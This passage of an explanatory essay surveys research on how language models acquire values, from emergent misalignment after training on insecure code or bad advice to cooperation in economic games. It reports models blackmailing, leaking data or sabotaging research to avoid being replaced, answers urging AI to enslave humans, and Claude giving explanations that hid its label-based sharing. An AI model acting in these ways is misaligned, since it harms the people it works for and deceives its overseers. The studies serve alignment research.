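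The designer therefore needs a standard that did not come from the observed behaviour. Gabriel makes a similar point about correcting preferences that rest on ignorance or bad reasoning. He writes that once designers apply a "corrective lens or filter", the approach is "no longer strictly empiricist".

Oliveira and colleagues could reply that a society's laws and principles are also part of its culture, and that a machine can learn them by reading. This is a reasonable answer, because many societies have laws against things their members do. But someone has to decide that the law should override the practice, and the law may contain the same prejudice as the practice. Kim and colleagues give the example of Pennsylvania's constitutional convention, which voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote.

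Kim and colleagues propose combining observation with ethical principles that don't depend on it. One of their principles asks whether a person's reasons for acting would still work if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. Someone who steals a watch because they want it and can get away with it fails this test, because if everyone did so, shops would install better security and the thief could no longer get away with it. The principle comes from reasoning about consistency, while observation helps establish how shops would respond. This approach is attractive, but philosophers disagree about which principles to start from, so a designer who picks one is still choosing for everyone else.

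Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people concerned to make that choice together. They also think Gabriel's broadest aim, a machine that does what it morally ought to do, is hard to put into practice. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) also calls his definition of values vague, and defines them instead as the criteria people use when they choose something for more than its usefulness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose narrower standards suited to a machine's role. A good assistant, for instance, would respect its user's values and leave hard choices to the user, but refuse to harm others directly. Everyone with a stake in these standards would negotiate them, and people's preferences would serve as evidence about them.

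Agreement can also produce unjust rules, depending largely on who takes part. It did so in the Pennsylvania vote, which excluded the people it harmed most. The cooking agents' training data came entirely from players in the easier kitchen. The player who needed the onions was a bot, so nobody on that side had a say in how much the agents should share.

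## What language models learn from demonstrations

The cooking agents learned from about 3,000 short recordings of people carrying onions. Companies that build chatbots also rely on imitation, but their examples are conversations. A developer first trains a language model to predict the next piece of a huge body of text, in units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The developer then fine-tunes the model on example conversations, adjusting its internal weights to make the demonstrated replies more probable. For a conversation *x* and a reply made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training reduces

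$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the token that the demonstrator used. This is behavioural cloning applied to text, but the earlier training has already exposed the model to the way cautious people, villains and saints tend to talk. Fine-tuning can therefore fit the examples either by learning the replies piecemeal or by strengthening one of these familiar patterns.

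Language models wrote most of the demonstrations in the experiments below, so the results are evidence about imitation in general, not about what a machine would learn from watching people. AI-written examples may also pass on traits they never mention. Hughes (2026) reported in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that models can inherit such traits from other models' training data.

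### Risky choices and self-descriptions

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of always choosing the riskier of two options, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller, certain one. Wang, Engels and colleagues explain in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) that the examples never labelled either option as risky. Still, when Betley's team asked a model how it would describe its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

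In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google. For example, they asked it whether it preferred risk or safety, and had it rate its appetite for risk from 0 to 100. All its answers to the test questions matched the trained behaviour. They also trained a larger model to write insecure code, and it described its code accurately in 85% of answers.

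Nobody trained these models to describe themselves, so they generalised from the examples, perhaps through a simple mechanism. Wang and Engels's team found that fine-tuning on risky or safe choices mostly added a constant shift to the model's internal activity, whatever text it was reading. When they translated the shift learned from safe choices into words, the closest matches included "cautious" and "lowering". Adding such a shift by hand produced the same self-descriptions. They suggest that the model already had a concept of risk and that training strengthened it. If so, a model could call itself risk-seeking without examining its own choices.

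*Emergent Introspective Awareness* describes a result that is harder to explain this way. Other researchers trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different features of the options, and it could then report those weights accurately. A single push towards one concept could hardly produce a list of numbers. One could test an altruism weight the same way, by training a model on choices made with λ = 0.27 and asking it how much weight it gives another person's interests.

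The learned habits were also narrower than their names suggest. Bozoukov and colleagues found that the pushes learned from risky choices and from insecure code pointed in almost unrelated directions, though in people we might expect reckless gambling and careless programming to go together. When the team applied the push from one task to the other, only about 10–22% of self-descriptions fitted the new task.

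### Bad examples that spread

Another experiment by Betley and colleagues, first reported in 2025, showed a much wider effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the published paper, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers proposed that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this spread "emergent misalignment".

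*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, reproduced the effect with bad advice. The team had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, from health to car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields led to misconduct outside that field. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on the correct answers had no such effect, so the bad advice caused the misconduct, not the fine-tuning itself. The misconduct appeared when only 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but with code, 75% of the examples had to be bad.

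The OpenAI team then looked for a cause inside the network using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features. They found a feature that normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down suppressed misconduct in the fine-tuned models. Their explanation is that the model had already learned to imitate such characters in its earlier training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens one of them because this makes the advice more probable, which also brings out the character's other bad behaviour.

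In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that the model takes on an evil character. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each of 822 test questions was to the training examples. The further away a question was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Models that they had only instructed to act as an evil character did not show this pattern. Changing the form of the examples but not their content, by rewriting medical advice as computer code or code as advice, reduced misconduct by 52.5% on average.

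These findings count against a complete change of character, but they are consistent with a partial one. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on wrong advice gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time. These answers were most common on questions about safety and harm, which were closest to its training, and less common on questions about its worldview and everyday relationships. A complete change of character should affect topics more evenly, but bad career advice still affected answers that had nothing to do with careers.

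The effect can be fragile. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers mixed ordinary chat data with the bad examples, and only one of their six models became significantly misaligned, at 18%. Wang and Dupré la Tour's team also reversed the misconduct with about 120 examples of secure code, but *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reason to be wary of such quick recoveries. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to erase the misconduct, largely because the good and bad replies differed in length. After matching the lengths, the researchers could move the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

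*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, covering eight models and 13 sets of bad examples. For 12 of the sets, the researchers trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with good replies, and these copies showed almost no increase in misconduct. They also measured eight kinds of misconduct separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in different ways, so it is imprecise to say that a model "became bad", just as it is to say that an agent "learned altruism".

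Fine-tuning a model on examples written by people may change its behaviour in ways the examples don't demonstrate. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless human-written data, and after only five to ten training steps its answers became mildly misaligned and slightly incoherent.

### Good examples and their side effects

Good conduct can also spread from one kind of request to others. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of a small model that had no safety training and gave unsafe replies to more than 90% of harmful requests. They used 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful replies and half good replies to a single kind of harmful request, such as help with harassing someone. On a test covering many other kinds of harm, even the worst copy gave harmful replies about 56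 percentage points less often than the original. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports a similar spread when developers reward beneficial traits instead of demonstrating them.

Del Pinal's team also varied the moral outlook behind the replies. Another model wrote them following one of four sets of principles, based on consequences, duty, virtue or obedience to humans. The prompts were the same for all four sets, and most of the replies presumably declined to help. Yet the copies trained on consequence-based replies agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with statements about duty, while duty-based replies had the opposite effect. The obedience principles carried over less clearly. So a model can learn more from how a reply is worded than from the decision it contains. However, the copies may partly have been echoing each theory's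 vocabulary, because the test measured which statements they would endorse, not how they would act.

Demonstrations of a trait that sounds good can also teach a model bad traits. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, fine-tuned three models on 50 demonstrations of one trait at a time, then measured 23 others. Training on cooperation made the models more willing to help a user harm, sabotage or retaliate against someone, by 0.84 standard deviations on the researchers' scale. It also made them more punitive, by 0.62, and lowered their scores for caring about the user. Perhaps some of the cooperation examples taught the models to go along with requests, which is different from wanting people to do well.

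Part of this may have had little to do with cooperation. In one of the three models, training on the other traits raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 on average and lowered care for the user by 0.99. Examples that demonstrated nothing in particular had similar but smaller effects on both traits. Any fine-tuning may weaken some of the character that developers had given this model. Hunter and colleagues also ran each combination of trait, method and model only once.

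The side effects were hard to predict. Forecasts based on how traits correlate in humans had a correlation of only 0.32 with the actual results, and forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, did about as well. The best method was to run the same training on a different model and use its results as the forecast, which gave a correlation of 0.71. A developer who trains a model on demonstrations of generosity should therefore test it for changes in many other traits too.

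### The cheese experiment

In all these studies, the examples left open how the model should generalise. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, tested whether explaining the examples beforehand could control how the model generalised.

Researchers wanted a model to learn to prefer affordable, accessible things to expensive and scarce ones, but gave it only conversations about cheese. In one, the assistant says it prefers cream cheese to Brie. That choice could reflect a preference for affordable things, for American things, or just for cream cheese.

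The experiment had three stages:

1. The researchers wrote two specifications, documents describing how a model should behave. Both contained the same cheese preferences, but one explained them by affordability and the other by pro-American values.
2. They took two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta that had not yet had any training as an assistant. They trained each on a varied collection of AI-written documents discussing one of the specifications.
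3. They fine-tuned both copies on exactly the same cheese conversations.

The copy trained on the affordability documents then preferred cheaper items in areas the cheese data did not cover, such as art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on the pro-American documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

The documents state the values outright, so the researchers tested whether the documents alone could explain the result. They trained further copies on the documents and on general instructions, but not on the cheese conversations. These copies generalised their specification's values less well than copies trained on both the documents and the conversations. The researchers repeated the training with four random seeds, so the difference is unlikely to come from one lucky run. The cheese conversations therefore strengthened a preference about clothes or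 economic policy, although they mentioned neither.

A simple Bayesian calculation gives a rough picture of how this could happen. Suppose the affordability documents leave a model with the probabilities in the middle column below, and the cheese conversations are ten times as likely under each of the first three explanations as under the last.

| Explanation of the assistant's behaviour | Before the cheese conversations | After |
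|---|---|---|
| It values affordable things | 30% | 77% |
| It favours American things | 1% | 3% |
| It just likes those cheeses | 1% | 3% |
| It has no particular preferences | 68% | 18% |

The conversations raise the probability of the first three explanations by the same factor, so their order stays the same. But they make it much more likely that the assistant has some preference, and most of that increase goes to the preference the documents had already made plausible. With the pro-American documents, the first two rows would swap places. The example shows how identical demonstrations could strengthen two different values, depending on the documents, though a neural network doesn't literally carry out this calculation.

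The documents thus served as Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, supplying information that the behaviour could not. The experiment is limited evidence about learning by observation alone, because the model learned each value from a written account of it. A parent might similarly explain a rule before showing a child how to follow it. The values were also simple, and the model was small.

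Li and Wichers's team then tried the method on more serious behaviour. In their test, a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. The specification explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The examples were simple, single-exchange conversations that did not resemble the test.

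Together, the documents and examples reduced the rate of misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, examples that also included written-out reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%. Neither the documents nor the examples alone came close to the combined result.

### Teaching Claude why

Earlier research by Anthropic had found that models from across the industry, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes chose blackmail or other misconduct in such fictional dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what the company tried in response.

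In their main experiments, they further trained Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of scenario, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The rates below are averages across the three. They show whether a model refrains from harming people, but not whether it would give anything up to help them.

| Additional training examples | Amount | Rate of misconduct |
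|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusing, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The 15% result is surprisingly poor. The researchers generated about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant faced a dilemma much like those in the test, and kept only the ones where it did not misbehave. Training on these removed less than a third of the misconduct.

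To get better examples, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its replies, then deleted the instructions before training. In the best set, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI, oppose deception, speak up against rules it found unjust and leave final decisions to humans. The model then discussed ethics and values at more length in its replies, and training on those replies brought the rate down to about 3%. The researchers conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions.

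This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, though, because the extra instructions also asked for different conduct, such as being open about a problem and objecting through proper channels. In one published sample from the improved set, the assistant plans to document the situation and raise its concerns, while in a sample from the plain set, it refuses to sabotage a rival and gives some reasons. So the two sets probably differed in what the assistant did as well as in how much it explained. A cleaner test would keep every action the same and add or remove only the explanation.

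The advice examples are more impressive because they differ so much from the test. In these, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only has to give good advice. In one, a security engineer at a power company asks whether to let automated defences act more freely without human approval. Training on three million tokens of such conversations worked as well as training on about 28 times as much material modelled on the test. It also improved the model's results on a wider automated assessment of its behaviour more than training on imitations of the test did.

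The results depended heavily on the last step in preparing the advice. Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have, and rewrote the reply to fit it more closely. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. So conversations about ethics were not enough, even when a model instructed to follow the constitution wrote the first draft. The rewriting may have supplied better reasons, better advice or both, but it isn't clear which.

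Kutasov and colleagues list several limits. Their experiments mostly used one company's small and medium-sized models, and their tests cover only some of the ways a model could do harm. They also used other methods, such as training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI, so the improvement in later Claude models doesn't show how much the advice contributed.

### Too little information, or too few good examples?

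These results may mean that demonstrations alone don't determine which values a model learns. A refusal to blackmail someone could come from respect for that person, from a rule about blackmail or from a habit of refusing anything that resembles a trap. Explanations guide how the model generalises from the refusals. This interpretation fits the cheese experiment well and would explain the poor result from 10,000 plain refusals.

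On the other reading, developers mainly need better or more varied demonstrations. The rewriting step in Anthropic's pipeline supports this, because it changed only the quality of the replies. Variety also helped when Kutasov and colleagues added more varied background instructions, and descriptions of software tools the model didn't need, to training conversations in which users asked for something harmful. Further training on this mixture produced a small but significant improvement on the three scenarios.

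More examples can also make up some of the difference. Li, Wichers and colleagues increased the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the explanatory documents the same. The models trained on the documents did better at every dataset size. But with Qwen3-32B and examples that included written-out reasoning, the gap closed at the largest sizes, as both versions came close to zero misconduct. A harder test might still have shown a difference. The researchers also ran this comparison with only one random seed.

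That result supports demonstrations alone less than it seems to, because the examples that caught up contained reasoning as well as conduct. Without written-out reasoning, the same model needed about 60 times as many examples to match its performance with the documents. If that ratio holds at the top of the range, 80,000 plain examples did about as well as 1,300 examples preceded by an explanation.

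Like reasons, more detailed rules may also help. Li and Wichers's team compared a specification of five bare rules with two longer versions, one that added reasons for the rules and one that added more detailed rules. Both additions reduced misconduct, but the reasons were better at stopping a model from misusing its own safety rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the reasons.

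The two readings are easier to reconcile if we separate the number of demonstrations from their variety. Another 10,000 conversations that favour cream cheese over Brie would not show whether the assistant prefers cheap cheese or American cheese. A few in which it turns down an expensive American cheese for a cheap imported one would show that it cares about price, even without an explanation. Varying how much a cook gave up by sharing an onion distinguished the spiteful cook from the altruistic one in the same way. But the developer has to think of a rival explanation before choosing demonstrations to test it, and a habit of helping people has many more possible explanations than a taste in cheese. Explaining the value to the model is an easier way to deal with the ones nobody has thought of.

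Explanations also have a weakness, because a model trained on admirable reasoning may learn to write it without acting on it. The fall in misconduct shows that the training changed what Claude did as well as what it wrote, but not whether the reasons it writes produce its choices. Researchers could test this by changing a scenario so that the stated reason no longer applies. For example, suppose a model says it won't leak a file because the leak would hurt an employee. If that is its real reason, it should be more willing to leak the file when nobody would be hurt.

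## Generosity in language models and where it comes from

Before any fine-tuning, a language model learns to predict human writing. In that writing, people thank each other, argue about what they owe strangers, and explain why they gave or didn't. If an agent can learn altruism from a record of human life, a language model might have learned some from this text.

The text that models learn from is an imperfect record of behaviour, since people may praise generosity more often than they practise it. It also includes economics textbooks that explain why a selfish player should give nothing. Fine-tuning then changes the model again, so a chatbot's generosity could come from human text, fine-tuning or both.

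### How models play

One common test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tests models on a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting brings more points whatever the other player does, but two cooperators do better than two defectors.

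Affonso ran 38 games with 25 models from seven developers, labelling the options with neutral letters. The models performed similarly in auctions and coordination games but differed in games that tested cooperation. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, cooperated 1.5% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. People cooperate about 37% of the time in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

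Models from the same developer could also differ a lot. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso describes these changes as drift between generations. Size seems to matter too, because the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

The averages don't show how the models responded to the other player's moves. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after the other player had cooperated, but in only 4.5% after the other player had defected. It mostly copied the other player's last move, so its average depended heavily on its opponents. Those opponents were simple programs with fixed strategies, whereas the smaller models also played one another. More cooperative opponents would hardly have raised GPT-5 Nano's average, however,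 because it cooperated only about 2% of the time even after the other player had cooperated.

A player who cooperates only to get something back should stop in the final round, as Gemini 3 Pro did. It cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth round, compared with 10–20% for people. Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself. The result is evidence against a careful calculation of future returns, but it doesn't show that the models care about their partners. A player that copies its partner's last move would also cooperate in the final round if the partner had just done so. Affonso acknowledges that these models may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game.

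### Does reasoning make models less generous?

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a single-round public goods game 100 times. It contributed 96 times when it answered directly, but only about a third of the time when it worked through the decision in 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut its contributions by more than half.

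They then compared ordinary models with versions of them, or related models, that reason before answering. Each cell below gives the ordinary model's figure first and the reasoning model's second.

| Models | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in the public goods game | Share given away in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
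| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

The reasoning models gave less in every game, though the drop was small for Claude in two of them. Giving less also lowered their earnings as a group. Over ten rounds, groups of four o1 models earned an average of 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of four GPT-4o models.

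Part of the effect may come from what the models reasoned about. In one of Li and Shirado's examples, GPT-4o broke the decision into five steps, the last of which was to "ensure self-interest". Including that step partly settled the decision in advance.

Results for newer models are less clear. In Affonso's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated between 39% and 40% of the time both with and without extended thinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without extended thinking and 26.5% with it. *HarvestBench* (2026), which measures whether models will pay to avoid killing animals in a farming game, reports that models with higher thinking were not more merciful.

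The setting can also matter more than the reasoning. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) had 225 agents choose where to live in a simulated city of nine blocks. An agent's satisfaction was highest in a half-full block, and it was higher in a block that was 60% full (0.9) than in one that was 40% full (0.8). Moving to the fuller block could therefore benefit an agent while keeping the city from its best arrangement, in which every block is half full.

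DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently put the city's total ahead of their own scores, even though DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma or public goods game. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini mostly put their own scores first, but became more altruistic when the agents could post on a shared message board. Every agent had instructions to consider both its own satisfaction and the total, which may explain why DeepSeek-R1 behaved so differently here. Reasoning may mainly help a model pursue whatever its instructions present as the goal.

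### Before and after fine-tuning

Researchers can separate the influence of human text from that of later training by testing the same model before and after that training. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven families of small, publicly available models. Each family had a base version trained only to predict text, a version fine-tuned on demonstrations, and a version then trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same version played each other for 200 rounds and could see either the last two rounds or the last forty.

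When the models could see forty rounds, the versions fine-tuned on demonstrations and the fully trained versions both cooperated less on average than the base versions in all six games with two possible actions. In one of these games, each of three players could pay to give something to the other two. The base versions paid about 54% of the time, the demonstration-tuned versions 13–16%, and the fully trained versions 9–12%.

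The base versions may not have been responding much to the game, so these results don't establish that human text made the models generous and later training made them selfish. Their 54% is close to what random choice would produce, and it hardly changed when the total benefit to the other players fell from 2.4 times what the giver gave up to 1.1 times. Base versions did go well above half in some games. For example, they joined a group project about 87% of the time, but this could have been selfish, because members gained more than they would have by staying out if enough players joined.

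The later versions' cooperation also depended more on earlier rounds. Showing forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 8 points in the versions trained on demonstrations and 11 points in those given the further training, compared with about 1 point in the base versions. Perhaps the later versions had become better at detecting when a partner failed to cooperate. In a seventh game, where players name an amount of money and the one who names less gets a bonus, the later versions were more cooperative than the base versions. Liu and colleagues' results therefore show that fine-tuning can change cooperation a lot, but they are weak evidence that the base models had absorbed generosity from human text.

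Developers may also make their models more cooperative. In Affonso's comparison, a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Affonso attributes the differences mainly to later training, since all the models start by learning from similar kinds of text. That is plausible, but developers also choose different text, and comparing finished models can't separate the effects of text from those of later training.

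Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) says the company seeks to cultivate "good judgment and sound values" in Claude's responses, and that each Claude model reflects a slightly different approach to character training. Claude's high rate of cooperation is therefore a poor guide to what a model would pick up from human writing alone. Human text probably gives a model many generous and selfish patterns, and later training helps determine which of them users see.

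### Texts about well-behaved AI

Researchers can also change the text a model learns from and keep everything else the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on different collections of text. They then asked the models thousands of questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown.

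For some of the collections, the researchers had other AI models write millions of documents about how AI systems behave in situations like those in the questions. These documents included news articles, lectures and science fiction, and made up about 1% of the training text. The researchers held back some questions and generated no documents for them.

| Training text | Misaligned answers, questions with matching documents | Misaligned answers, questions kept back |
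|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% on the held-out questions is the more important result, because the model's training included no documents written for those questions. The effect also survived later training. After the same fine-tuning, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The effect of documents about badly behaved AI did not last, and after fine-tuning the model trained on them gave fewer misaligned answers than the one trained on ordinary text.

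The experiment is good evidence that what a model reads affects how it answers later, but it didn't test whether models learn kindness from observing people. AI systems wrote the documents, which were also about AI systems. The documents gave examples of behaviour and explained why the AI in the story had avoided the other action. The questions were about what an AI assistant would do, and the documents had described that same character. This is closer to a child reading many stories about how good children behave than to a child watching a neighbour share food.

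The questions also concerned deception, flattery and the pursuit of power, and a model can avoid all of these without giving up anything for others. Tice and colleagues could test whether models absorb altruism from human text by adding the same amount of writing about generous people, with no mention of AI, and seeing whether the model gives more away.

### Turning generosity up and down

Knowing where a model's generosity came from would not tell us what it consists of. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) point out in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* that a model may cooperate because it gives weight to the other player's interests, expects something in return or has misjudged its opponent. People watching the cooks faced the same problem, and Abels and colleagues tackle it in a similar way. They fit a formula with weights on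 a model's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and harm to the environment, and add separate terms for short-sighted planning, random lapses and a habit of repeating the last action.

The researchers also measured each model's preferences with 15 established tests. These preferences did not consistently predict how the model behaved in three social dilemmas, although a formula fitted to one dilemma helped somewhat to predict behaviour in the other two. A model that splits money generously in a simple test may therefore act differently when several aims conflict.

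With a language model, researchers can go further and change its internal activity while it decides. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, in three steps:

1. They gave the model 100 units of money to divide with a stranger, and told it that it was either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The rest of the wording stayed the same. It gave away 49.1% as a generous decision maker and 22.1% as a selfish one. With neither word, it gave 46.4%, well above the human average of about 28%.
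2. With a sparse autoencoder, the tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features, they found 2,048 features whose activity differed consistently between the two instructions, even when they varied the wording and the amount of money.
3. They combined the differences in 655 of these features into a direction *f*, running from selfish to generous, and added it to the model's activity *h* in further games.

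The change in the last step is

$$h' = h + \alpha f$$

where α sets how hard to push. A positive α pushes towards the generous pattern and a negative one towards the selfish pattern.

In the trust game, the model normally invested 16.4% of its money in the other player, compared with 43.2% at α = 1 and 2.8% at α = −1. The push also changed how much the model contributed in a public goods game. It hardly affected the answers to three number puzzles unrelated to sharing, so it wasn't just making every number bigger.

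Because the instructions and the model's weights stayed the same, the change in activity must have caused the change in investment. Zhang and colleagues also ran the "generous" instruction while replacing the activity of one group of features with its values under the "selfish" instruction. This cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points when they replaced the same number of features chosen at random from the rest of the 2,048.

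What the features represent is much less clear. The researchers found them by contrasting two words, so the features could stand for concern for the other player, a preference for equal splits or the role of a generous character in a story. Investing in the trust game is also not necessarily generous, since an investor may hope to get back more than they put in.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Pushing the model towards generosity raised the minimum share it would accept as the second player. A player that only wanted the other to do well would accept a smaller share, because refusing leaves the other with nothing. A preference for equal splits fits this result better, and the features that Zhang and colleagues linked to fairness tended to promote words such as "split" and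 "equal".

An internal switch for cooperation can also depend on what the options are called. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found that three larger models always cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma when they answered without reasoning first. In a smaller model, which usually defected, they found a single internal direction that could move its choice from certain defection to almost certain cooperation. But these effects depended on the options being named "Cooperate" and "Defect". With neutral labels, the larger models no longer always cooperated, although the other player had just as much to gain. The models had probably learned from human text that the word "cooperate" sounds better than "defect".

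To look for concern for others, researchers would need a contrast other than "generous" and "selfish". They could keep the wording almost the same and change only whether a gift would help the recipient. Features that responded to this difference, and that increased giving only when it helped, would be better candidates for representing concern.

### How models treat other models

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for something close to motivational altruism in more realistic work. They define welfare regard as a tendency to consider whether one's actions will help or hurt others, for those others' sake and not because they are useful. The others in their study were AI models, and it is uncertain whether these have welfare.

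The researchers placed five models in seven work settings with other AI models. In one setting, the model's jobs filled a shared computing queue, so another agent that arrived couldn't run anything. In another, the model managed a subordinate that had just received insulting comments about its code. In a third, it saw messages from a peer stuck on a difficult proof, and in a fourth, it had to design an experiment that might distress the model being studied.

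Claude Opus 4.8's behaviour counted as welfare regard 38% of the time, averaged across the settings. The other four models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3) ranged from 27% to 32%. These averages combine different kinds of help. Grok was the most willing to give up its own place in the queue, but it never comforted the struggling peer. Claude comforted other agents more often than it gave up resources for them, while GPT did the opposite.

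Claude behaved in some ways as we would expect if it were concerned for others. It kept working on its own task when a peer seemed calm or mildly upset, and nearly always helped when the peer expressed great distress. When it monitored conversations between agents, it could step in to stop hostile language, but only by leaving other conversations unchecked. In half of the test conversations, the number left unchecked affected whether Claude stepped in. In those conversations, it always stepped in when fewer than three others would go unchecked, and did so less often as the number rose.

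Claude was also more careful with experiments on larger models. When the researchers asked it to make a false promise to a very small model, it said that "lying to a 0.5B parameter model isn't a meaningful ethical issue". A possible defence of this distinction is that larger models may be more likely to have interests.

Claude's response to names is harder to defend. In a setting where agents competed for resources, Cassel and colleagues sometimes gave the other agent a false label. Claude shared with a GPT model labelled as Claude 51% of the time, and with a Claude model labelled as GPT 15% of the time. The label had a clear effect on sharing, but the other agent's actual model did not. Claude seldom mentioned this when it explained its choices. It usually said that sharing was efficient when the other agent was labelled as Claude, and that it had to focus on its own task when the agent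 had a different label.

The role Claude was playing also mattered. Claude, Gemini and GPT together comforted a subordinate in 43% of cases but a peer in only 14%, which suggests they were partly following human customs about how managers should treat their staff. Gemini told one insulted subordinate, "You are a highly valued member of this team", which could have come from a kind manager's email. A model that has learned from millions of such emails can write one without having a view on whether the recipient can suffer.

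Cassel and colleagues claim to have measured only "apparent" welfare regard. A model might help another agent because it avoids anything resembling harm, because its trained helpfulness extends to other agents, or because it sees the other agent as part of a shared project or even a shared self. A model that says it is worried about another model may be acting for a different reason. The researchers also had to assume that what is good for people, such as kind words and finishing a task, is good for AI models too.

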